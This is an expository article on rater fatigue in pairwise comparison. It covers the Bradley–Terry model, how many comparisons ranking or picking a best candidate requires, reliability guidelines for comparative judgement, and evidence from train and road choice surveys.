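# Rater Fatigue in Pairwise Comparison: How Many Comparisons to Ask For, and How Often

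## What raters are asked to do, and how their answers can worsen

Pairwise comparison measures quality or preference by showing a person, called a rater, two candidates and asking which is better. The candidates can be two answers from a language model, two school essays, two commuting routes or two designs. From enough of these choices, a statistician can recover a ranking or a score for each candidate. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the theory behind the method in 1927, and it is now the source of much of the human judgment used to train and rank AI systems. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 1,225 for fifty candidates to 124,750 for five hundred. A rater who works through even a few hundred pairs may answer the last ones less carefully than the first, and this decline is called rater fatigue when the earlier questions cause it.

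### A single comparison

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is still safe. Answer A says in two sentences to throw the rice away, because bacteria may have made a toxin that reheating does not destroy. Answer B gives four well-organised paragraphs on storing rice and, in the third, advises reheating it until it steams. The rater has to read both, notice that they conflict, know or look up which is right, and weigh one dangerous sentence against three helpful paragraphs before clicking on the better answer. A careful rater picks A, but someone on the two-hundredth pair of the afternoon may notice only that B is longer and better laid out, and pick it.

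The rules for comparing answers vary. On LMArena, a public website since renamed Arena, visitors see the answers of two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a dataset of such votes, visitors could also declare a tie. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes stricter rules. Its sixteen raters had to read both model-written research reports in each pair in full and could not declare a tie. At least three raters judged each pair, and the majority decided.

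Scoring items out of five requires a rater to keep the same standard throughout the job, so that a 4 in the morning means the same as a 4 in the afternoon, and the same as a colleague's 4. Comparing items doesn't require this consistency, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for chatbot dialogues. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), scoring scales can vary substantially between people even after careful training, and within one person from day to day.

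In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 paintings, first by scoring them from 1 to 5 and later by comparing pairs. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The experts' rankings agreed more when they were based on comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for scores, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Each comparison-based ranking drew on more judgments, which might explain some of the gap, but the gap remained when the counts were equalised. The experts also already knew the paintings by the time they compared them, and Zhao and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out an effect of this. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) found a difference in the same direction when people judged how human-like computer-generated gestures looked, with reliability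 between raters of 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for scores.

Using comparisons instead of scores means asking many more questions, which can tire raters. The painting experts spent about 115 hours in total, 108 on comparisons and 7 on scores. Each expert compared 612 pairs but scored only 50 paintings, so most of the extra time came from the number of questions, not their difficulty. Each comparison also carries little information, a drawback that Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) weigh against the gain in consistency in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

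Four kinds of work depend on pairwise comparison. AI developers use comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which output people will prefer and stands in for them during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work for simulated robots and Atari games. Others use comparisons to rank finished outputs or essays; Arena, for example, reported in 2026 that its users had cast more than 82 million votes. Survey researchers, especially in transport, ask people to choose between hypothetical options to learn what they value. In interactive search, a program generates new candidates from those a person favours. *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures* (Ramírez, Romero and Ventura, 2024), for example, used engineers' judgments to redirect a search for ways to structure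 a program. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) calls user fatigue the biggest drawback of such searches, because a person has to work alongside a computer that does not tire.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its scale

To turn choices into scores, most of this work relies on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With a term for the rater's precision added, it reads:

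$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha(s_A-s_B))}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two candidates. Only their difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The scale, $\alpha$, measures how strongly the rater's choices follow real differences. At $\alpha = 0$ every answer is a coin toss, and when $\alpha$ is large the better candidate wins almost every time. One derivation assumes that the rater perceives each candidate's score, multiplied by $\alpha$, plus a random disturbance, and picks whichever candidate looks better. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the formula above. The scale therefore measures signal relative to noise. Writers on reward models often call it the rationality coefficient and write it $\beta$.

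If a rater judges a pair correctly 80% of the time at $\alpha = 1$, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference in scores is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Halving the scale to $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers the exponent to 0.69, which is $\ln 2$, so the odds drop to 2 to 1 and the rater is right only two times in three. Halving the scale always takes the square root of the odds, so a 95% pair becomes an 81% pair and a 60% pair becomes a 55% pair.

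Choosing "correctly" means agreeing with the underlying scores, and in matters of taste there is no answer key for those. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project on text summaries in which the researchers themselves agreed with one another in only about 73% of cases, so a good deal of disagreement is unrelated to fatigue. Only the product $\alpha(s_A-s_B)$ can be estimated from the choices, so near-even votes may come from a careless rater or from candidates that really are close. Survey researchers handle this by fixing the scale at 1 for the first question and estimating it relative to that at each later position.

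Scale also doesn't describe every kind of carelessness. A rater with a low scale still gets very unequal pairs right, but one who occasionally clicks without looking will get some of those wrong too. The share of such clicks is called the lapse rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed a lapse rate of 10%, which caps accuracy at 95% even for the most obvious pairs, since half of the blind clicks are right by chance.

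### Load, fatigue, boredom and learning

Cognitive load is the mental effort a question demands while the rater is answering it. *Ergonomic human-robot collaboration in industry*, a review, defines it as the amount of processing that a task imposes on a person. *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a study of how to measure mental workload, emphasizes demand relative to a person's capacity, which explains why the rice question would take a food inspector very little effort. Load varies greatly between studies that all count "comparisons". Christiano and colleagues' contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically answered within three to five seconds. The sixteen raters of research reports had to read two whole documents before they could answer.

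Fatigue builds up across questions. *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue* (Skau, Sundberg and Kuhn, 2021) separates fatigability, a measured drop in performance over time on a task, from the sensation of fatigue, the feeling of needing rest or of getting too little result for the effort. For planning comparisons, the drop in performance is what matters, provided that the earlier questions caused it.

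How tired raters feel can be a poor guide to how much their judgments have worsened. In *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* (Simon, Takács and colleagues, 2020), 41 young adults judged which ear had heard the first of two tones. The gap they needed between the tones grew by about 18 milliseconds from the first to the last of four consecutive runs, each about two minutes long. They also felt more tired by the end of the session, but there was almost no correlation between the increase in tiredness and the decline in judgment. Judging the order of two tones is very different from comparing two essays, so the speed of the decline does not carry over. The mismatch is still a reason not to rely on asking raters whether they are tired.

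Mental effort probably adds to raters' fatigue. In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, people's reported fatigue rose with the effort they had just exerted, but did not rise after rest periods of the same length. If judging works the same way, an hour of hard pairs should tire a rater more than an hour of easy ones. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test cognitive tasks.

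Boredom is hard to distinguish from fatigue. Theorists usually attribute boredom to too little demand and fatigue to too much, but Simon and colleagues found the evidence for this distinction ambiguous and treated boredom as a special type of fatigue. Laboratory tasks tend to produce both at once. *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue* tested three tasks meant to cause fatigue and found that, on average, all of them also increased boredom and sleepiness and lowered motivation. In *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue*, Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026) describe experiments in which people worked until their performance fell below a set threshold, which took some 9 minutes and others 120. Boredom was the most prominent of the feelings they traced as they worked.

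Exhaustion and boredom cannot be told apart from a rater's answers alone. Both make raters look less closely, so their choices follow the real differences less strongly and the estimated scale falls. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, a study of choice surveys, conclude that analysts cannot distinguish the two in practice, and use "fatigue" for both. An experimenter might be able to distinguish them better by varying rest and variety separately.

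Learning has the opposite effect to fatigue. As raters get used to the task, they make fewer mistakes, and the scale rises. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, expect this to matter particularly in reward-model work, where the task may be unfamiliar at first and the questions later become repetitive. Learning and fatigue can occur together, so accuracy may hold steady over an hour even when both are substantial. Learning can also change the scores themselves. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may discover what they want during a survey, in which case late answers would differ from early ones without being worse.

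### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A fall in scale produces random error, which more answers can reduce. If five raters like the one above, each right two times in three, judge the pair independently, the majority verdict is right 79% of the time. That is almost exactly the accuracy of one fresh rater, but it takes five times as many answers.

Collecting more comparisons does not correct a shift in one direction. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list several habits that can cause such a shift, including choosing whatever comes first or last and "straightlining", which means giving the same response regardless of the question. How much harm these habits do depends on the layout. A rater who always clicks on the left adds only noise if the software places the candidates at random, but inflates a new model's vote count if that model's answer is always on the left.

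Random placement cannot correct a bias towards a feature of the candidates themselves. Suppose that raters favour longer answers, and that in the rice example this bias adds 1 unit to the exponent in favour of B. A fresh rater, at $\alpha = 1$, has an exponent of $1.39 - 1 = 0.39$ and still picks A about 60% of the time. If the scale halves while the bias stays the same, the exponent becomes $0.69 - 1 = -0.31$, and the rater picks A only 42% of the time. A majority of five such raters picks A 36% of the time, and adding more raters drives that figure towards zero. A bias that fresh raters usually overcome can therefore determine the majority choice of tired ones, and a reward model trained on those answers will learn to favour length. This calculation assumes that the bias holds steady as raters tire. Whether real biases hold steady, weaken or grow is an empirical question.

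### Budget, raters and consultations

Complaints that a project asks people "too many questions" can refer to any of three quantities. The comparison budget is the total number of comparisons across all raters. The number of comparisons per rater determines how tired each person gets. Consultation frequency is how often a running process, such as training or a search, requests answers from a person, and it applies only where there is such a process.

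Christiano and colleagues allotted 700 comparisons to a simulated robotics task and 5,500 to an Atari game. They asked contractors for several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Contractors received the comparisons during training, at a rate that fell by about half each time the number of training steps doubled.

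The total number of comparisons, the number per rater, and how often raters are consulted can vary independently. Arena has collected 82 million votes, but with more than ten million monthly users, that comes to fewer than ten or so per person. Zhao and colleagues needed far fewer comparisons in total but asked each expert to judge 612 pairs, each on five qualities. They didn't have to decide how often to consult the experts, because all the paintings existed before the work began. By contrast, a designer steering a search may make perhaps sixty comparisons in all, but the program can request them in two sittings of thirty or in thirty interruptions of two.

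## How many comparisons a set of candidates needs

The number of comparisons to ask for depends on how the results will be used. A designer steering a search may only want the best of thirty designs. An exam board has to place every essay, because each belongs to a student. The developer of a reward model wants a rule for scoring new answers, and has little use for an exact ranking of the ones in the training set. Even with the same candidates and raters, the number of comparisons needed for these purposes can differ by a factor of ten or more.

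### Counts for raters who make no mistakes

Suppose that raters are always right. A set of $n$ candidates has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, because each candidate can be paired with $n-1$ others and multiplying $n$ by $n-1$ counts every pair twice.

Finding only the best candidate takes far fewer comparisons. The rater compares two candidates, keeps the winner, compares it with a third, and continues until no candidates are left, which takes $n-1$ comparisons. No method can do it with fewer, because each comparison produces one loser and every candidate except the best must lose at least once to be ruled out.

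A full ranking takes more comparisons than that. There are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible orders, and each comparison splits the remaining ones into two groups, one for each answer. In the worst case, the answer always leaves the larger group, so no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orders. Guaranteeing a full ranking therefore takes at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons.

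| Candidates | Every pair, $n(n-1)/2$ | Best candidate only, $n-1$ | Full ranking, at least $\log_2(n!)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 | about 22 |
| 30 | 435 | 29 | about 108 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | about 525 |

Ordinary sorting methods come close to the floor in the last column. In binary insertion, the rater compares each new candidate with the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it has a place. For 100 candidates, this takes at most 573 comparisons. The saving over judging every pair grows with the number of candidates. Going from 100 to 200 candidates raises the floor from 525 to about 1,245 and the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. Grouping near-duplicates before judging starts reduces $n$.

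Binary insertion only works if each answer arrives before the next question is chosen. If the planner has to fix the list of pairs in advance, the list must include every possible pair to guarantee a full ranking, even with perfect raters. Only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours in the true order ranks higher, and nobody knows beforehand which candidates are neighbours.

### What mistakes add

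Raters make mistakes, and the obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. *Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) works out how many comparisons are needed when each answer is independently correct with at least some fixed probability above one half. A single wrong majority can eliminate the best candidate. This has more chances to happen when there are more candidates, so each comparison needs more repeats, and the total number of comparisons for $n$ candidates grows as $n \log n$.

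Feige and colleagues also found a method that needs fewer comparisons. Candidates meet in a knockout tournament, with one comparison per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on. The total for $n$ candidates stays below $3n$ comparisons because half of them go out in the first round and few matches are long. If raters are right 90% of the time on any pair, the best of 16 candidates wins a tournament of single comparisons 66% of the time and this one 86% of the time. With 1,024 candidates, the figures are 35% and 86%. Tripling the number of comparisons in every match raises the 86% to 97%.

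In general, finding the best of $n$ candidates with a probability $Q$ of failure takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $n\log(1/Q)$. Ranking all the candidates takes a number roughly proportional to $n\log(n/Q)$. For a fixed $Q$, the number needed for a ranking grows at the same rate as the minimum for perfect raters, so mistakes multiply it by a roughly constant factor.

The size of that factor matters a great deal when raters tire. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, derived the number of comparisons needed to find the best candidate when each answer is wrong with probability $p$:

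$$\frac{n\,\ln(1/Q)}{(1-2p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, did the same for a full ranking:

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)}+\frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n\log_2 n$$

Here $I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the information in one answer, in bits. A perfect answer carries one bit, an answer that is right 80% of the time carries 0.28, and one that is right two times in three carries 0.08. The first term in the brackets comes from the roughly $n \log_2 n$ bits needed to identify one of $n!$ orders. The second accounts for checking each candidate against its neighbour until the risk of a mistake anywhere in the list is small.

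Halving a rater's scale, as in the earlier example, lowers accuracy from 80% to about 67%. At a 1% risk of choosing the wrong candidate, finding the best one then takes 19.9 comparisons per candidate instead of 5.5. The multiplier for a full ranking rises from 4.4 to 15.2. Both tasks therefore need about three and a half times as many comparisons. The formulas are exact only in the limit, for very small risks or very long lists, so the ratio is a better guide than the totals.

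### Close candidates

The formulas above treat every pair as equally hard. In the Bradley–Terry model, accuracy falls towards 50% as two scores converge, and the number of comparisons needed to separate the candidates rises steeply. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two AI models. If the better model wins a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of the comparisons, detecting the difference takes about $2.63/\delta^2$ judgments. The constant comes from the standard calculation for a test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. Those two requirements contribute 1.96 and 1.28 standard errors, and one judgment has a variance of about a quarter, which gives $(1.96+1.28)^2/4 \approx 2.63$.

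A pair that raters get right 80% of the time therefore needs about 29 judgments, or 95 if the raters' scale has halved. For nearly equal candidates, halving the scale halves $\delta$ and quadruples the number of judgments needed. Lee works through an example in which a model wins 56% of the time, and the rule gives 731 judgments.

Many real pairs are much easier to separate than that. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena's older site, the median margin was 0.32, which would take 26 judgments to detect. One pair in ten had a margin of 0.08 or less and needed about 400 or more. Lee suspects that clear-cut pairs are over-represented in this group because they tend to attract more votes. It therefore makes sense to collect a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, estimate $\delta$, and then decide whether the comparison is feasible. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate,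 though. With 50 judgments, the standard error of the win rate is about 0.07, larger than the 0.06 margin in Lee's example.

The number of comparisons needed to choose a shortlist depends partly on how close the candidates are at the cut-off. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) considers raters who judge randomly drawn pairs and a planner who keeps the $k$ of $n$ candidates with the most wins. It reports that the number of comparisons needed is on the order of $n \log n$ divided by the square of the gap between the last candidate on the shortlist and the first one off it. The gap is the difference in their chances of beating a randomly chosen rival. Halving it quadruples the number of comparisons, so a planner who can adjust the length of the shortlist may need far fewer by cutting where the gap is wide.

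Repeated questions only help if the answers are independent, and one person asked twice about the same two essays may well make the same mistake twice. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied what is possible when each pair can have only one answer. The exact order of a long list then cannot be recovered reliably, because the order of two neighbours depends on a single unreliable answer. But on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons are still enough for an approximate order. With high probability, no candidate is more than a constant multiple of $\log n$ places from its true position, and the average displacement does not grow with the length of the list. That is accurate enough to sort essays into broad grades, but it does not guarantee that the top-ranked essay is the best.

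In a simulation with 15 candidates, *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) showed that 45 well-chosen pairs were enough to find the best candidate about as often as all 105 pairs, even when noise caused the analysis to miss it in about a third of runs. At three increasing levels of noise, the success rates were 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% with 45 pairs, and 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5% with all 105. The simulation's scoring method is normally used when raters also state how much better the winner is, so raters who only pick a winner might need to answer more questions.

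### When a few features explain the ranking

So far, the planner could use an answer about A and B to infer something about C and D only if a chain of comparisons connected them. But if the candidates have known features that explain the rater's preferences, one answer can determine the preferred candidate in many pairs.

Suppose that 100 commuting routes differ only in time and cost, and that a traveller ranks them by cost plus a fixed value for each minute. The ranking then depends on one unknown, the value of a minute. If the traveller picks a route that is ten minutes longer and two euros cheaper, they value a minute at less than 20 cents. Each pair of routes gives at most one such threshold, so there are at most 4,950. The planner can find the traveller's ranking with 13 questions by always asking about the middle threshold of those still in doubt, since $2^{13}$ is 8,192, which is more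 than 4,950. The floor of 525 does not apply, because nearly all of the $100!$ orders are impossible for anyone who chooses in this way.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) extends this idea to $d$ features. It treats each candidate as a point in $d$-dimensional space and assumes that the rater prefers candidates closer to some ideal point. Ranking by a weighted sum of features is a special case. The number of possible rankings then grows roughly as $n^{2d}$ instead of $n!$, which lowers the floor to about $2d\log_2 n$ questions, or about 27 for 100 candidates with two features. The procedure takes candidates in random order and asks the rater about a pair only if earlier answers don't already determine the result. The chance of having to ask how a new candidate compares with a given one of the $k$ already ranked falls as $1/k^2$. On average the procedure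 needs on the order of $d\log n$ questions, and in simulations with 100 candidates it never needed more than twice the floor.

This result holds only if the planner knows every candidate's features in advance, the rater follows them exactly, and the answers contain no mistakes. It is also an average, and even with two features, some arrangements of candidates require at least $n-1$ questions.

The pairs must also be chosen one at a time. Jamieson and Nowak prove that if the pairs are chosen at random, raters have to judge almost all of them to determine the exact ranking. In the commuting example, the traveller's value lies between two neighbouring thresholds, and a random sample settles the ranking only if it includes both of the pairs that set those thresholds. A sample of 3,500 pairs has a one in two chance of including both. An approximate ranking takes far fewer comparisons. A random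 sample of 100 pairs would, on average, leave only about 2% of all pairs undecided, so the case for careful selection is weaker if a few neighbours can be in the wrong order.

Jamieson and Nowak also tested an error-tolerant version of their method on people's judgments of how similar 100 recorded sounds were. The data held only one judgment per pair, so instead of repeating a doubtful comparison, the method compared both sounds with up to 15 others that might lie between them. It used 14.5% of the possible comparisons when the sounds had positions in two dimensions, and 18.5% in three. The resulting rankings disagreed with the human judgments on 31% and 29% of pairs. Rankings read directly from the positions disagreed on 23% and 21%, so most of the disagreement came from describing the sounds with so few dimensions. The researchers computed the positions from the same similarity data that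 the method was meant to avoid collecting, so a new project would have to get the positions some other way.

Reward models likewise need fewer comparisons because what they learn from some pairs carries over to others. But a neural network also has to learn which features matter, so putting a value of $d$ into the formula won't give the number of comparisons it needs. A developer can instead train on increasing numbers of comparisons and see when predictions on a held-out set stop improving.

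### A fixed number per candidate

People who assess essays by pairwise comparison usually follow a simpler rule, which is to put each essay in a fixed number of comparisons. Each comparison involves two essays, so if each essay appears ten times, $n$ essays need $5n$ comparisons, or 500 for 100 essays.

Published advice counts either the total number of comparisons or the number each candidate appears in. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) recommends "ten comparisons for every representation", where a representation is a candidate. This means ten times as many comparisons as candidates, so each candidate appears in twenty. Someone who takes the phrase to mean ten appearances per candidate will collect half the recommended number. For 21 candidates, the rule requires 210 comparisons, as many as comparing every possible pair once. With fewer candidates,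 some pairs have to be repeated.

Advice of this kind aims at a target for reliability, the extent to which differences in the scores reflect real differences between candidates. The usual measure is scale separation reliability, or SSR:

$$\text{SSR}=\frac{SD^2-MSE}{SD^2}$$

$SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores, and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. If the variance is 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.8, the SSR is $(4 - 0.8)/4 = 0.8$, so about 80% of the variance reflects real differences between candidates. The standard errors come from the Bradley–Terry model, so the SSR depends on that model being right. It can be too high if raters apply different standards, or if software chooses pairs based on earlier answers.

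Split-half reliability is a more direct check. The analyst randomly divides the raters into two groups, computes scores from each group and correlates the two sets. The analyst then repeats this, often 100 times, and takes the median so that the result doesn't depend on one particular split. The result shows whether another set of raters would produce similar scores, but it underestimates the reliability of the full data because each group supplies only half the comparisons. A standard correction turns a split-half value of $\rho$ into $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, which raises .70 to .82.

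Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 assessments and found that each candidate needed to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of .70, and in 26 to 37 for .90. Kinnear and colleagues collected 101 datasets from 41 papers, about three-quarters of them from education. For the 64 datasets in which software had not actively chosen the pairs, they concluded that 20 appearances per candidate tended to give a scale separation reliability (SSR) of at least .80. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, recommend at least 41 appearances, based on simulations.

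| Source | Appearances per candidate | Total for 100 candidates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues | 10–14 | 500–700 | reliability of .70 |
| Kinnear and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 | reliability of .80 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 | reliability of .90 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | 41 | 2,050 | trustworthy estimate of the reliability |

Most of the disagreement comes from the recommendations serving different purposes. Kinnear and colleagues describe their advice as more lenient than earlier guidelines, but 20 appearances for an SSR of .80 falls between the two ranges from 2019. They set the target at .80 instead of the customary .70 because SSR is usually higher than split-half reliability. When they computed both measures on half of each dataset's raters, an SSR above .80 coincided with a split-half value above .70 in 32 of 35 cases.

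The figure of 41 is the number of appearances each candidate needs for the SSR to reliably fall no more than .10 below the true reliability. Crompvoets and colleagues simulated sets of 20 to 100 candidates whose true scores they knew. They based the figure on the most demanding case, 20 candidates with closely bunched scores, because nobody running a real assessment knows how far apart the candidates are. A margin of .05 would take 72 appearances. They say that fewer than 41 may produce perfectly good scores, but that it is difficult to know this from the SSR. An exam board that has to defend its reliability figure has reason to collect that many comparisons, but a team choosing which prototype to develop probably doesn't.

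None of these numbers guarantees a result. In Kinnear and colleagues' data, the number of appearances explained only 28% of the variation in SSR between studies. Their fitted line predicts an SSR of about .85 at 20 appearances, and doubling to 40 adds only .02. Their evidence also comes mostly from light workloads. The median was 42 comparisons per rater, and in 76% of the datasets raters averaged fewer than 100. There is therefore less evidence for the rule when a planner reaches 20 appearances by giving a few people several hundred pairs each.

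A team that only needs a ranking can sometimes stop early. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of speech generators for Indian languages, found that about 100 raters were enough to produce a ranking of seven systems that correlated at .95 with the final one. The scores were still imprecise, so small differences between neighbouring systems meant little. Having the raters judge more sentences made the scores more precise but hardly changed the ranking.

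Zhao and colleagues looked for a similar levelling-off before asking their painting experts to judge 612 of the 1,225 pairs in each set of fifty. They had an AI model judge all 1,225, then recomputed the scores from random samples of its answers. Agreement between these scores and those from the full set levelled off well before 612 pairs, which suggests that the experts could have judged fewer. However, a model's mistakes may not resemble an expert's. Each sample was also part of the full set it was compared with, which makes agreement look better than it would against fresh answers.

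### When raters want different things

In three of the datasets that Kinnear and colleagues collected, ordinary consumers tasted coffee, ice cream or pizza. Each product appeared in more than 100 comparisons, yet SSR stayed below .80, probably because people's tastes differ. More comparisons will measure the average preference more precisely, but the candidate with the best average vote may not be the one that suits people best overall.

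Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer A, by 1 unit in the exponent of the Bradley–Terry formula, and 30% strongly prefer B, by 3 units. On average, B is ahead by 0.2 units. But A wins 73% of the comparisons judged by its supporters and 5% of those judged by B's, or 53% overall, so asking more people makes it more certain that A will win.

Gölz and colleagues proved that one comparison per person can be too few to identify the candidate that is best on average, however many people take part. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proposes showing the same person the same pair several times for the same task, because how consistently someone picks one candidate reveals how strongly they prefer it. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest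 gap between two candidates' average scores. Halving the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats rather than doubling the number. The proof assumes that every repeat is a fresh judgment, but people who remember their last answer may give it again.

Giving each rater very few pairs is the simplest protection against fatigue, but this result shows that it can have a drawback. Aiyer and Shao note that an Arena dataset from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per person. With so few votes from each person, we can find out which model people choose more often but learn much less about how strongly each of them cares.

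### From the total to each rater's share

If each of $n$ candidates appears $k$ times and there are $R$ raters, each rater judges $nk/(2R)$ pairs. *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering* (Walland, 2022) describes a study of examiners' experiences of judging 150 essays from GCSE English Language, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. Each essay appeared in 20 pairs, so there were $150 \times 20/2 = 1{,}500$ comparisons, about 13% of the 11,175 possible pairs. Each of the fifteen examiners judged 100 pairs.

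With the same essays and examiners, 12 appearances per essay would have required each examiner to judge 60 pairs, and 41 appearances would have required 205. The exam board would have needed 16 more examiners to reach 41 appearances while keeping each examiner to 100 pairs.

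## How many comparisons one rater can make before answers worsen

The totals so far are based on the assumption that an examiner's 205th judgment is as good as the first. Most of the evidence on this comes from choice surveys in transport, health and environmental economics. Researchers in these fields ask each person far fewer questions than an exam board does, but they have a good test for whether answers get worse.

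### Testing for a decline

Preferences have no correct answers, so researchers cannot check the late answers for errors. Instead, they use the Bradley–Terry formula with the same scores throughout the questionnaire but a separate scale for each position, measured relative to an early question. A falling scale suggests fatigue, and a rising one suggests learning.

Suppose many people compare the same two train services, some as their second question and others as their twelfth. If 80% of the first group pick the better one, the log-odds are $\ln(80/20)$, or 1.39. If only 61% of the second group do, the log-odds are 0.45, so the scale has fallen to about a third of its earlier value. In a real survey, people see different pairs, and the analyst builds each score from features such as fare and travel time.

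Some variation between positions is bound to occur by chance, so the analyst fits the model twice, once with a single scale and once with a separate scale for each position, and checks how much better the second version predicts the choices, usually by comparing log-likelihoods. With 14 extra scales, chance alone would raise the log-likelihood by more than 12 units only about one time in twenty.

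The test requires each person to get the questions in a different random order. If everyone starts with the easy pairs, choices will look more consistent at the start even if nobody tires. In a Dutch survey on train travel, interviewers always began with a pair in which one train was clearly better, to check that people understood the task. The estimated scale for that question was 3.4 times the scale for the next one, too large a drop to be fatigue from a single question. Active selection can cause the same problem, because software that chooses pairs to refine a ranking tends to ask about closer pairs as it goes. Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies of fatigue randomised the order.

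A random order also protects the results from fatigue. If everyone judged fares first and comfort last, raters' fatigue would make comfort seem less important than it is.

### The train survey behind the worry

People who claim that respondents tire quickly usually cite the Dutch survey. Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, analysed the answers of 243 people who chose between train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. Each person had a set of nine services, and a computer showed pairs from it until it could infer the person's full ranking, which took 10 to 16 questions, or about 13 on average.

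The scale fell almost steadily. The table leaves out the easy opening pair and shows how the fall would affect accuracy on a pair that people initially get right 80% of the time.

| Position of the question | Scale | Share choosing the better train |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 4–5 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 6–7 | 0.71 | 73% |
| 8–9 | 0.66 | 71% |
| 10–11 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 12–13 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 14 or later | 0.36 | 62% |

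Separate scales improved the log-likelihood by 56 units, far more than chance would produce. When Bradley and Daly replaced the real answers with simulated ones whose randomness stayed constant, the decline disappeared. By Lee's rule of thumb, establishing which train is better would take about 29 judgments at the start of this survey and about 200 at the twelfth question.

The late answers were noisier, but this had little effect on the estimated value of an hour's travel time, which was 11.60 guilders with a single scale and 11.24 with scales that varied by position. Bradley and Daly credit the random order for this. They recommend "not offering more than 10 or so choice comparisons", and add that the number may vary with the difficulty of the choices and the length of the survey.

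The steepest drop in the scale, from 0.62 to 0.37 between the 11th and 12th questions, is also the least certain. Everyone answered at least ten questions, but people began to finish after that, so the group answering question 12 was different from the group answering question 5. Some of the drop may reflect who was left.

The choice of pairs may have contributed too. To rank nine services in so few questions, the software probably skipped pairs whose result it could already infer, so the pairs each person found close would come last. A model based on average tastes would treat some of these pairs as easy and count the person's near-even choices as noise. The simulation could not have revealed this because it gave everyone the same tastes.

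Hess and colleagues, including Daly, suggest that people may have grown tired or bored because they kept seeing the same nine services. If so, the result is less relevant to most choice surveys, which show new options each time, and more relevant to ranking essays or AI models, where raters see the same candidates repeatedly.

### Later surveys

Hess and colleagues applied the test to five surveys from four countries, with about 7,000 respondents in total and 8 to 16 questions each, in randomised order. None showed a consistent fall in scale, and several showed signs of a rise.

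A British survey came closest to ordinary pairwise comparison. In it, 397 people made 15 choices between two rail journeys, trading off time, cost and safety. Relative to the first question, the scale was 2.06 at the twelfth and 1.61 at the last. These estimates are rough, and only the one for the twelfth question differed significantly from 1. In a model that allowed tastes to differ between people, the scale dropped at first and then varied without a pattern. In one sample from a toll-road survey in Atlanta, the scale rose gradually to 1.23 by the eighth and last question. Among Sydney commuters, it was 1.34 at the last of 16 questions, though that rise could be due to chance.

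One Danish sample is only an apparent exception. Its scale fell to 0.35 at the second question and never fully recovered because people had started to pay attention to the journeys. On the first question, they had chosen the left-hand option so often that travel time had no detectable influence on their answers. The model allowed for a preference for the left, so it could predict these choices well, which produced a high scale.

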